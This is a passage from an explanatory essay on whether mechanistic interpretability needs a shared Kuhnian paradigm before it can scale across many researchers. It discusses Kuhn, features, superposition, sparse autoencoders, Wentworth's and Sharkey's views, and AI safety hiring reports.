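# Does interpretability need a shared paradigm before it can be scaled across many researchers?

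## What a paradigm is and what interpretability researchers study

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, and they usually do not know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover those steps from the network's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical standard for success, under which a network is understood when people can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as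 controlling it more precisely.

Some interpretability researchers think the field cannot make good use of many more people until it agrees on what it studies, which methods to use, and what counts as a result. They call such agreement a paradigm and say the field lacks one. Others answer that it already has one, or that it can grow without one.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "scale". The plainest meaning is headcount: more people hold the job and publish papers. A field can also divide its labour more finely, so that one group builds tools, another uses them to label the parts of a network, and another checks the labels. Or its results can add up, which happens when a researcher can take somebody else's finding as a premise and start from there. These come apart easily. Twenty teams that each invent a method and try it on a network of their own choosing make a larger field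 with no more division of labour than a single team had. Turn the same twenty teams into toolmakers, labellers and checkers, and the work may still not accumulate, if the checkers use a test that the labellers reject. A funder can buy headcount directly. The dispute is about whether the results would add up, and "scaling across researchers" means adding people so that they do. (Interpretability papers also speak of scaling a method to larger models, which is a separate matter.)

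### Kuhn's account of how a science matures

The idea that a science needs a paradigm comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. During a year among social scientists that began in 1958, he was struck by how often they argued about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists rarely did, though Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) traced the difference to what he called paradigms, achievements that everyone in a scientific community recognises and that for a time supply it with model problems and solutions.

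A young science usually has competing schools instead of a shared paradigm. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton. One school held that light was particles given off by bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another that the medium interacted with something the eye sent out. Each school emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best, and made ad hoc additions to explain the rest or left them for later. Since no writer could assume that readers shared his basic beliefs, each rebuilt the field from its foundations, chose his own experiments, and wrote as much to answer the rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn accepted that these writers were scientists and credited them with much of the material Newton later used, but he thought their combined output was "something less than science".

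The schools decline when one achievement attracts most of the next generation, as Benjamin Franklin's theory did in the study of electricity. The winning theory only has to look better than its rivals on a few problems that the group considers acute, and at the start it is mostly a promise of further success. Once newcomers learn from the same worked models, textbooks can cover the foundations, and a researcher can begin where the textbook stops. Researchers then write short papers for colleagues instead of books for the general reader, and people who hold on to an older view lose their audience.

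Kuhn used the term "normal science" for the work that follows. Scientists measure the facts that matter under the paradigm more precisely, bring theory and observation into closer agreement, and fill in what the theory left open. For example, Newton's work implied that a single constant governs gravitational attraction everywhere, but for a century after the *Principia* nobody built an apparatus that could measure it. Kuhn compared such tasks to puzzles. A scientist who takes one on assumes that it has a solution, and if he fails, his colleagues blame him rather than the theory. This picture appeals to anyone who wants to put many people to work, because many researchers can work on separate puzzles at once if none of them has to argue for the foundations first.

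Eventually some result doesn't fit the paradigm. Kuhn called such a result an anomaly, and he stressed that most anomalies alarm nobody. For sixty years, Newton's theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the earth. Astronomers mostly waited, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory, not in the theory itself. An anomaly becomes a crisis, a general loss of confidence, when it calls something fundamental into question, blocks an application that people need, or resists the best researchers' efforts for too long. During one such crisis, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics. In a crisis, researchers propose many different partial repairs, until they can no longer agree on what the paradigm is.

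Some crises end when ordinary work solves the problem, and others when scientists shelve it for a later generation. The rest end in a revolution, or paradigm shift, in which a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn insisted that scientists never abandon a paradigm until they have another to put in its place. He also held that the choice between two paradigms is unusually hard to settle by argument, because a scientist who learns a paradigm acquires "theory, methods, and standards together". The two sides therefore disagree about what would count as a solution.

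Interpretability researchers adopted this vocabulary early. In *Zoom In*, an OpenAI essay that proposed studying networks neuron by neuron, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm felt "eerily reminiscent" of their own. They credited the comparison to conversations with Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind. They blurred a distinction by using Kuhn's term "extraordinary science" both for fields that have never had a paradigm and for fields whose paradigm is in crisis. Kuhn saw the resemblance between the two, but he thought that researchers in a crisis disagree about less and know better what they disagree about. The usual claim about interpretability is that its schools have never shared a paradigm.

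### Masterman's complaint and the 1969 postscript

Kuhn's use of the word "paradigm" drew criticism even before his book came out. According to Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, the chemist James Conant warned Kuhn in a letter of June 1961 that readers might dismiss him as a man who used the word as a "magic verbal wand". The best-known criticism came from Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, whose *The Nature of a Paradigm* listed the different senses in which Kuhn used the term. Kindi gives her total as twenty-one, though Kuhn remembered it as twenty-two.

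Masterman was a sympathetic reader, and she followed her complaint by sorting the senses of "paradigm" into three groups. In some passages a paradigm is a way of seeing the world, in others an achievement that a community recognises, and in others a concrete artefact that people use to solve puzzles. She thought the artefact was the philosophically important one, because people can use it before any theory exists. A young field without a theory would have no paradigm if a paradigm were a world-view or a theory, but it may have a device for solving puzzles long before anybody can explain why the device works.

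Kuhn replied in a 1969 postscript to the book's second edition. He attributed most of the variety to careless style and kept two senses. He renamed the broad one the disciplinary matrix, meaning everything the members of a community share that explains why they communicate so easily and judge so alike. It includes formulas that nobody in the group disputes, such as f = ma; models, such as the picture of a gas as tiny billiard balls; and values, such as the preference for quantitative predictions over qualitative ones. People can share a value, such as consistency, and still apply it differently. Einstein found the old quantum theory intolerably inconsistent, while Bohr expected the difficulty to work itself out.

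The matrix has one more component, and this is the narrow sense, the one that had led Kuhn to the word "paradigm" in the first place. He renamed it the exemplar. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem from which students learn to pose and solve others. Kuhn's argument for its importance starts from a familiar experience. A student reads a chapter of a physics textbook, understands all of it, and then cannot do the exercises at the end. The formula alone does not help enough, because it takes a different form in each case. For a falling stone, f = ma becomes

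mg = m · d²s/dt²

where s is the distance fallen, and for a simple pendulum of length l at angle θ it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml · d²θ/dt².

The student gets past the difficulty when he learns to see how a new problem resembles one he has already solved. Kuhn thought research advances the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's point-pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing from a hole as a pendulum of Huygens's kind.

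Kuhn also conceded in the postscript that every scientific community has a paradigm in the broad sense, including the competing schools of a field's early period. People who quote him on young sciences tend to leave this out. His 1962 preface had already granted these schools "something much like a paradigm". As a field matures, the kind of paradigm it has changes. The mature kind identifies hard puzzles, offers clues to their solution, and assures a clever enough practitioner of success. So "pre-paradigmatic" is best taken to mean that a field's competing schools have no paradigm in common.

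Kuhn added that a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of people rather than to a subject. He had small groups in mind, with perhaps a hundred members and sometimes far fewer. How much a group must agree on depends on what it does. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared the law of constant proportions and the use of combining weights, which Dalton's atomic theory had made common, but they still disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist.

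Someone who uses "paradigm" to mean an exemplar can conclude that interpretability has one by pointing to a solved problem that newcomers imitate, while someone who means the whole matrix can conclude that it has none because researchers disagree over standards of evidence. Both may be right about the facts, and much of the later dispute is about which meaning the word should have.

### Features, circuits and superposition

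The most basic thing a field can agree on is what it studies. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The difficulties begin at the first step, breaking the network into parts.

A network consists of layers of neurons. In a simple network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, Olah and colleagues found many neurons that seem to stand for one thing, such as curves at a particular angle or the heads of dogs. But one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to make it respond as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and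 shiny car bonnets, which have no shape in common. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. They make a network hard to interpret because the possible meanings multiply. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible connections.

A *feature* is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a cat face here". Researchers dispute the exact definition, and *Zoom In* alone supports more than one. Its glossary defines a feature as any function that assigns one number to each input, which makes the cat-and-car neuron a feature, though an impure one. The essay also says that features correspond to *directions*. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as "neuron 1 and neuron 2 in equal parts", so a feature need not correspond to any single neuron.

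A *circuit* is a set of connected features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. It gets strong input from features for windows in the upper part of its view and for wheels in the lower part, and these features and their connections form a small circuit. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the car feature no longer has its own neuron and is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

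They called this *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a cat produces the activations (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a car (0.71, 0.71). Three features then share two neurons, and neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars. A researcher who looked only at neuron 1 couldn't tell a car from a weak cat activation, but one who looked at both neurons could, because the car has its own direction, halfway between the other two.

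With this arrangement, a picture of a faint cat and a faint dog, each at strength 0.71, produces exactly the same activations as a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together. It also works better in large layers. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and features along such directions hardly interfere.

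### How a sparse autoencoder separates cats from cars

In the made-up layer the three directions are known from the start. In a real network nobody knows them, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they want to study. Given a list of activations x, its first half, the encoder, computes a strength f₁, f₂, … for every entry in a large dictionary, usually with far more entries than the layer has neurons. No strength can be negative. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that entry's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. In the common form of the method, training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

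L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The sum in brackets is the sparsity penalty. It grows with the strengths of the active entries, so a description with a few active entries usually has a smaller penalty than one with many. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

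Suppose the SAE receives the car from the made-up layer, (0.71, 0.71), and its dictionary contains the directions for cat, dog and car. It can rebuild the activations perfectly either as 0.71 of a cat plus 0.71 of a dog, at a penalty of 1.42λ, or as one car, at a penalty of λ. Training pushes the SAE towards the second description because its penalty is lower. The encoder can keep the cat entry at zero for the car by computing neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which gives 1 for the cat and 0 for the car. The dictionary now has separate entries for cats and cars, which a single neuron had mixed.

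The formula rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations, but nothing in it refers to cats. A person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate an entry and name it. Somebody also has to check whether the network itself uses that entry, as later tests of SAEs try to do. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the SAE is a proposed way to break the network into parts, and describing and testing those parts are separate steps. Two teams can use the same formula and disagree about whether the resulting entries are features.

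### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

The claim that interpretability needs a shared paradigm before it can scale has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that a paradigm is necessary, so adding researchers without one will not produce results that accumulate. A single field whose results accumulated as it grew, while its schools still disagreed about fundamentals, would refute this. The weak reading is that a paradigm is helpful, and that results accumulate more slowly or with more waste without one. A single counterexample is little evidence against the weak reading, so testing it requires comparing rates of progress and considering the drawbacks of agreement.

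One can believe that a paradigm is *sufficient* without believing either of the other claims. On this view, adding people will work once the field agrees. A funder who believed this would pay for consensus first and then hire freely. The claim is false if a field settles on a method and a way to score results, hundreds of people join, and nobody can predict or control a network any better than before.

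Kuhn gives less support to the bold version than his reputation suggests. He called shared commitment a prerequisite for normal science, a claim that is almost true by definition. He also wrote that a field with competing schools can still produce significant discoveries and inventions. His preface warns that having a paradigm is "not quite a sufficient criterion" even for calling a field mature.

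Whether interpretability needs a shared paradigm before it can scale also depends on what "paradigm" means. If a paradigm is whatever the members of any school share, the claim that one is needed is trivially true and useless to a funder, because every working group already has one. If a paradigm requires the whole field to agree on what its basic objects are, the claim is substantive, but the chemists who shared combining weights while disagreeing about atoms are evidence against it.

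## The case that agreement must come first

People who want interpretability to settle its concepts before it grows can cite Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that interpretability researchers had no consensus on what they were studying, which methods to use, or how to evaluate results. They quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as saying of the field, "I don't think we even have the right definitions." They took up Tom McGrath's comparison of interpretability to Kuhn's description of sciences without a paradigm, and they thought researchers in such fields struggle to be productive.

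Researchers disagreed, for instance, about whether networks contain meaningful features at all. Many thought it almost trivially true that some neurons detect things like floppy ears. Many others suspected that these neurons respond to textures and that earlier reports of object detectors were mistakes. The two groups had trouble even stating their disagreement because they lacked clear language to distinguish a neuron that detects an object from one that detects a texture the object usually has.

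But Olah and colleagues never said that growth should wait. They invited readers to join their project, an open collaboration that ran on Slack. They also made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative and compared to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly even if it might turn out to be wrong.

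So it takes some further argument to get from their diagnosis to the conclusion that growth should wait. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. More researchers speed up a field only if their results add up.
2. Results add up only if researchers share concepts and standards.
3. Interpretability researchers do not share concepts and standards.
4. So they should settle these before the field takes on many more people.

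Olah and colleagues held that interpretability researchers lacked shared concepts and standards, and they seem to have thought that this made results harder to build on. Researchers disagree about whether the field still lacks them. Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, denies that the field is pre-paradigmatic, while other researchers have examined the leading candidates for a paradigm and found each inadequate. The rest of the argument comes mostly from people who write about AI alignment, the wider problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Some complain that adding people to alignment research doesn't seem to produce more progress.

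### Wentworth on explaining one's frames

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives the fullest account of how a missing paradigm slows people down. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that his field lacks both the answers to its problems and the right "frames", or ways of setting those problems up. He explained in *The Plan* that lacking the right frames means, among other things, not knowing which questions are most important to ask.

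Wentworth quoted Kuhn on the early students of light, who each had to rebuild their subject from the foundations, and said that alignment researchers are in the same position. A physicist can send a colleague a measurement and expect them to see why it matters, but an alignment researcher has to explain why the problem is worth working on, why these tools might solve it, what kind of result to expect, and where the underlying intuitions came from. Wentworth told newcomers to put a lot of effort into these explanations because, in his view, that is how ideas spread and a paradigm eventually forms. It is also how researchers get funding and useful comments.

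Readers have to work just as hard. Wentworth advised newcomers to read widely in other people's approaches, so that they at least know which frames they don't understand. He also warned them that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, partly because there are too many and partly because explaining what is wrong with one takes so much work. So a finding can be correct and public, yet nobody builds on it because nobody has time to learn the way of thinking needed to understand it.

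The burden grows quickly with the number of schools. If every pair of schools has to work out how its ideas relate, n schools have n(n − 1)/2 relations to work out, which is 10 for five schools and 190 for twenty. With a common vocabulary, each school would need to translate its ideas only once. But researchers who join an existing school don't add to this number, so Wentworth's point is a much stronger argument against growth that multiplies approaches than against growth in general.

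The point may not carry over to interpretability. Wentworth described alignment as largely a problem that hasn't happened yet, on technology that nobody has invented yet. Interpretability researchers already have networks to experiment on. A commenter on Shimi's *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation* (2024) thought this made Kuhn's scheme *more* applicable to interpretability than to the rest of alignment, because a science needs something to test its theories on. But existing networks also let researchers who disagree about concepts test their claims. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, listed mechanistic interpretability as a possible exception to his rule that alignment research has little "ground truth".

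Wentworth's post is still a recruiting pitch. He thought the field's existing frames were inadequate and wanted people who would invent new ones, preferably people not committed to senior researchers' strategies.

### Results that help without adding up

Is it true that more researchers speed up a field only if their results add up? Not if the field mainly needs one very good idea. Suppose each independent attempt has a 2% chance of finding the right approach. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

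1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is about 18% for ten attempts and 64% for fifty. None of the failures has to contribute anything to the success. On this picture, a funder should pay for many attempts even if the researchers can't use one another's work.

Independence matters because if all fifty researchers make the same attempt, the chance of success is still 2%. Wentworth passed on a remark by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who try to find a new direction end up taking the obvious one that everybody has tried. To avoid this, Wentworth suggested that people use knowledge others in the field lack. He himself drew on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

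Researchers also have to recognise the good idea when it comes. If fifty schools each judge by their own standards, each may well decide that its own idea is the good one. So even a strategy that relies on a single success seems to need some agreement about how to evaluate ideas.

Researchers may not need to agree on much, though. In a reply under his post, Wentworth described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications. The two had very different views about what matters most and expected to rank applications very differently. But they expected to mostly agree on which ones deserved any money, since each was willing to fund work that made sense on a view he thought was plausible but probably wrong. This was a guess, and nobody tested it by having them grade the same applications. If they were right, people without a shared paradigm can still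 agree on a minimum standard, which is enough to keep many attempts going but not to determine which one has succeeded.

### The same activations, two conclusions

The most important premise is that results add up only if researchers share concepts, and there is a good argument for it. Kuhn held that without a paradigm, reasonable people can draw incompatible conclusions from the same observations. If that happens in interpretability, teams can't simply adopt each other's findings, because they don't accept them as findings.

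This can happen quite easily, for example in a layer with two neurons where a bicycle produces the activations (1, 0), a motorboat (0, 1) and a motorbike (1, 1). Two teams train the same sparse autoencoder on this layer. As with the car in the earlier example, the sparsity penalty is lower when a motorbike is represented by its own entry than by a bicycle entry plus a motorboat entry, so training favours a dictionary with a separate entry for each of the three.

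The first team concludes that the network has squeezed three features into two neurons, as expected under the superposition hypothesis. The second team says there are only two features, "has two wheels" (neuron 1) and "has an engine" (neuron 2), and a motorbike has both. On this account, the motorbike entry exists because the formula rewards short descriptions, so it reflects the autoencoder rather than the network. Both accounts fit every activation perfectly, so more data of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. Adding researchers won't settle it either, because they will join one side or the other.

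It might also help to look at what the later layers do with these neurons. If a later neuron that detects noisy things takes its input from neuron 2 alone, and so responds to both motorboats and motorbikes, that would favour the second team. If the later neurons respond to motorbikes and make no general use of engines, that would favour the first. But the test settles the dispute only if both teams accept that a feature is something the rest of the network uses. A team that defines a feature as any property one can read from the activations has no reason to accept this.

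So some agreement is necessary. Here the teams need to agree on a test, which they can do without sharing a theory of what networks are made of, much as nineteenth-century chemists agreed on combining weights while arguing about atoms.

Some results require even less agreement. Olah and colleagues used what they had learned about InceptionV1's curve detectors to build a replacement with every weight set by hand, and reported that it behaved much like the original. Someone who doubts that "features" are the basic units of neural networks can still run both versions, compare them, and use the result, though they might describe it differently.

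Results may also fail to accumulate because networks differ too much from one another. Olah and colleagues suspected that different networks learn similar features and circuits, but they admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. If they are right, researchers can build something like a periodic table of visual features and use findings about one network to study the next. Otherwise, the field will have to concentrate on a few important networks and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. Last year's results might then be of little use for studying this year's models, even if researchers agreed about everything. Shared concepts and standards are therefore not enough to make results accumulate, and disagreement may not be the cause when a field has trouble building on its own work.

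### Whether agreement can come before the work

Even if interpretability needs more agreement than it has, it doesn't follow that the field should reach agreement before it grows. That order makes sense only if researchers can reach agreement by some means other than doing a lot of interpretability.

Wentworth's emphasis on explanation might suggest that researchers would converge if they explained their frames to one another patiently enough. Critics of this advice think it gets Kuhn backwards. On Kuhn's account, practitioners adopt a paradigm because it solves a few problems they already regard as acute. They don't arrive at one by averaging the views of the existing schools. These critics would have researchers talk to other schools mainly to find out which problems those schools care about, and then solve one of them using their own ideas. They expect others to take up those ideas if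 the solution is impressive enough.

I think the critics are closer to Kuhn than Wentworth is, though they disagree with him less than it seems. Researchers from other schools have to understand a solution before it can impress them, so somebody has to explain it, and Wentworth never told people to explain frames instead of solving problems. Still, if paradigms come from successful work, a field that stops recruiting until it has a paradigm is holding back the work that would produce one.

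The history of thermometry supports the same conclusion. Shimi recommended Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* because it shows what scientists did when they had almost nothing to rely on. To make two instruments agree, they wanted "fixed points", events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But without a thermometer they could not know whether a point was fixed, and the temperature of boiling water turned out to be able to vary. They started with imperfect instruments, used them to find better fixed points, and repaired the foundations as they went, rather than first working out the right concept of temperature.

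Thermometry may have been an unusually easy case. Shimi noted that classical physics has regularities that most subjects lack, and a commenter pointed out that almost anything can serve as a crude thermometer, since objects in contact come to the same temperature. Neural networks have no property as convenient as this. But thermometry still shows that researchers can start measuring something before they agree on what it is.

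A better argument for waiting is that some work has to happen in order. A new concept may take years to develop, and the next one may depend on it, so extra people can't speed it up much. Other work divides easily. Imagine that interpretability needs 20 years of conceptual work by a small group and 300 person-years of divisible work, such as labelling the parts of a network. If the divisible work has to wait for the concepts, N researchers will finish everything after

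20 + 300/N years.

The work would take 30 years with 30 researchers and 25 years with 60, and no number of researchers could bring it below 20. Anyone who thinks interpretability is short of concepts has good reason to doubt that funding more researchers will help much.

But this assumes that the divisible work has to wait. If the 30 researchers start immediately, while the small group works on the concepts, the researchers finish labeling in ten years and the whole project takes 20. If the new concepts make half of the labels useless, redoing them takes 150 person-years, or five more years for the 30 researchers, and the project takes 25. If the new concepts make all the labels useless, the project takes 30 years, the same as if the researchers had waited.

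In this simple model, starting early never delays progress, but it does waste money on work that is later thrown away. That result doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. The case for waiting therefore has to rest on the claim that either the wasted money would do more good elsewhere or the crowd of researchers would slow down the small group working on the concepts. The amount wasted depends on how much early work survives a change of concepts, and some of it can survive. Newton used a good deal of what the rival schools of optics before him had found.

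### How far Kuhn can be trusted

Much of the case for agreement depends on Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, and the evidence for it is thinner than people who cite it usually admit. A commenter on Shimi's post complained that Kuhn's ideas have no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in his own book, but would change their mind if someone defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to measure and then tested the theory on data since the 1960s. The writer David Chapman was milder in a comment reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019), saying that philosophers of science had made a lot of progress in sorting out what Kuhn got right and wrong.

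The commenter on Shimi's post also doubted that Kuhn's examples fit AI safety. Physicists in different schools could disagree about what counted as an explanation, and so about what they were trying to achieve. People in AI safety mostly agree that they want an AI that is good for humanity, but are confused about how to get one. The commenter expected theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics. Researchers in a field like that can understand the broad outline of their subject fairly early, then spend most of their effort filling in mechanisms. If interpretability is like this, its researchers could communicate well enough to divide the work long before they had anything as tidy as Newton's laws.

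Kuhn's theory has little systematic support, but it might still be true, and results might not accumulate without a paradigm. Still, his similar claim about optics is not enough reason to accept that interpretability must have a paradigm before it grows.

### What it would mean for hiring, training and funding

A funder who accepted the whole argument would pay a few people to work on concepts and others to compare rival methods on the same networks and write clear accounts of what each school assumes. Large training programmes would come later, and any that ran in the meantime would teach several approaches rather than train each student in only one.

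Most AI safety organisations wanted to hire researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, according to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). The report, by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, drew on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations. It called these researchers "Iterators". Few organisations wanted "Connectors", who develop new ways of thinking about the problem. Small organisations typically already had one, the founder, whose idea everyone else had joined to work on. Funders of independent researchers likewise preferred proposals in a few promising directions to many new agendas.

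If the field lacks a paradigm, hiring Iterators looks like a mistake, because they do normal science and the field does not yet have a normal science for them to do. But their employers may know that a single organisation can have its own paradigm. Kuhn thought of paradigms as belonging to small groups, and an organisation built around one founder's idea could have everything its own Iterators need. Their results would build on one another inside the organisation, even if nobody outside could use them.

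The worry that adding many researchers would slow down those doing the conceptual work has better support. In late 2025, MATS did 23 more interviews and found that technical safety organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops. Kidd made a similar argument in 2023, saying that the scarce people were "research leads", who can choose a direction and take responsibility for it. These may well be the people a field would want thinking about its foundations. If growth means they spend their weeks supervising newcomers, they will have less time for that work.

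It's hard to tell from the interviews whether the missing paradigm causes this shortage. It may, because physics students can learn a great deal from textbooks, while a newcomer to alignment depends on knowledge that, as Kidd put it, is latent in mentors and hard to get in any other way. But MATS described such bottlenecks as natural in any rapidly growing field, and even a field with excellent textbooks would run short of senior people if it grew fast enough. The interviews also covered AI safety as a whole, not just interpretability, and MATS presented the later ones as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

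Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments. Work that can be divided among many researchers would then take little human effort, and the main constraint would be the concepts.

Kidd accepted that alignment is pre-paradigmatic but drew the opposite conclusion about growth. Because nobody knows which approach is right, he wanted more teams working in parallel on plans that would fail for different reasons. A reader who commented on Wentworth's post wanted agreement for another reason, to make growth possible. This reader knew of prominent researchers in another field who stayed out of AI safety because they found it hard to measure progress there, and hoped that a paradigm would bring in many academics. But the reader wanted to reach a paradigm by solving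 technical problems, and warned that people who stay too long at the level of research agendas risk getting little done.

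## The case that interpretability already has a paradigm

Lee Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argued that the field took nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and from connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units. If he is right, those who want to wait for a paradigm before scaling the field are wrong to assume that its researchers lack shared concepts and standards.

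Sharkey first made the argument in a talk at Google DeepMind, then published it as a blog post in June 2025 with a warning that it was "vague and handwavy". He used "paradigm" in roughly Kuhn's broad sense.

When Daniel Filan interviewed Sharkey for AXRP's *41* (2025), a podcast episode about parameter decomposition, he introduced him as best known for his early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sharkey's claim that SAEs are in trouble is more credible because he helped to establish the method. His team is now developing parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights rather than its activations, as a possible successor, so his view of what should replace SAEs deserves more caution.

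### What the field took from neuroscience

Sharkey's list of borrowed concepts starts with the idea that networks represent things at all. Neuroscientists and connectionists also held, long before the current work on neural networks, that many neurons can share in one representation, that the same neurons can carry several representations added together, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones, as they do in the visual system. He matched methods and standards in the same way:

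| Mechanistic interpretability | Neuroscience |
|---|---|
| Collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly | Hubel and Wiesel's work of 1959 on what individual neurons in the visual system respond to |
| Ablation, or switching off part of a network to see what changes | Burning or cooling part of a brain |
| Raising a neuron's activation artificially | Optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire |
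| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field published in 1996 |
| A "Donald Trump neuron" in an artificial network (2021) | A "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in a human brain (2005) |

Finally, the two fields share a standard for legitimate contributions, which a researcher can meet by showing that a neuron seems to take part in some interesting representation.

A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* with a background in neuroscience thought some of these parallels were superficial. Researchers in every experimental science turn things up or down to see what happens, so the use of ablation in two fields is little evidence that one learned it from the other. The commenter argued that if computational neuroscience had never existed, interpretability researchers would undoubtedly still switch off neurons, though they might make less use of dimensionality reduction,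 which compresses thousands of activations into a few numbers that a person can plot. The borrowed concepts also date from roughly the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience and AI overlapped so much that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked for a while in a psychology department. The commenter could think of no better parent for the field outside machine learning, but called this "a low bar".

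Sparse coding is a much stronger parallel than ablation because it is a specific technique with a documented history. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also traces SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding. It cites other early examples, such as Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study, which followed the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Some of the earlier work it names comes from outside neuroscience. In the 1990s, computer scientists extracted finite-state machines (simple step-by-step procedures) from trained networks, which the survey compares to the search for circuits in language models. The survey therefore gives more support to Sharkey's claim that the field's ideas are old than to his claim about where they came from.

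Sharkey does not think interpretability was lucky to inherit its paradigm from computational neuroscience. Brains are hard to experiment on, and that field has made little progress for the effort people have put into it. But he says of the paradigm that "just because we're not happy with it doesn't mean it's not there."

### Two waves

Extending Kuhn's scheme, Sharkey thinks that a subfield can have small paradigms of its own, which replace one another while the larger paradigm stays in place. He calls these waves and counts two so far in mechanistic interpretability.

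The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Deep networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images, but some machine learning researchers doubted that anyone could find meaningful structure inside them, so simply showing some was a contribution. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, made pictures of what activated the intermediate layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Sharkey says the field had won this argument by the time *Zoom In* named features and circuits as the things to study. Olah and colleagues themselves still described the question as contested in 2020, so he may be dating the victory a little early.

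Polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, were the anomaly that ended the first wave. As far as Sharkey knows, Nguyen and colleagues were the first to find them in deep networks, in 2016, and Olah was the first to stress, in 2018, how much trouble they would cause. Neuroscientists had known about a similar phenomenon, mixed selectivity, since perhaps 1998. Sharkey concludes that the crisis arose because interpretability researchers had failed to import the idea from neuroscience, their parent field.

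I think this detail counts against him. On Kuhn's account, people learn a paradigm by working through its solved problems. Somebody who had learned neuroscience that way would have expected neurons with mixed meanings. These neurons caused a crisis in interpretability, which suggests that many of its researchers were using methods that resembled those of neuroscience without learning its paradigm.

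The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks. Sparse autoencoders soon followed, and researchers shifted from studying single neurons to studying directions.

Some of what they did next looks very much like Kuhn's normal science. Take shrinkage, an early fault of SAEs. Suppose an SAE has found exactly the right direction for a feature whose true strength is a, and no other entry is active. Under the training formula given earlier, it chooses the strength f that makes

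(a − f)² + λf

as small as possible, which is f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE reports 0.9. It always reports too little, because the penalty rewards it for doing so. Several groups proposed repairs, and none of them had to question whether features were the right thing to look for.

Sharkey listed seven other anomalies that researchers had not solved, or had only partly solved, by mid-2025. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, illustrates some of them with the weekday and dog examples used here.

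- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and Sharkey suspects that many of the field's other conceptual problems follow from this.
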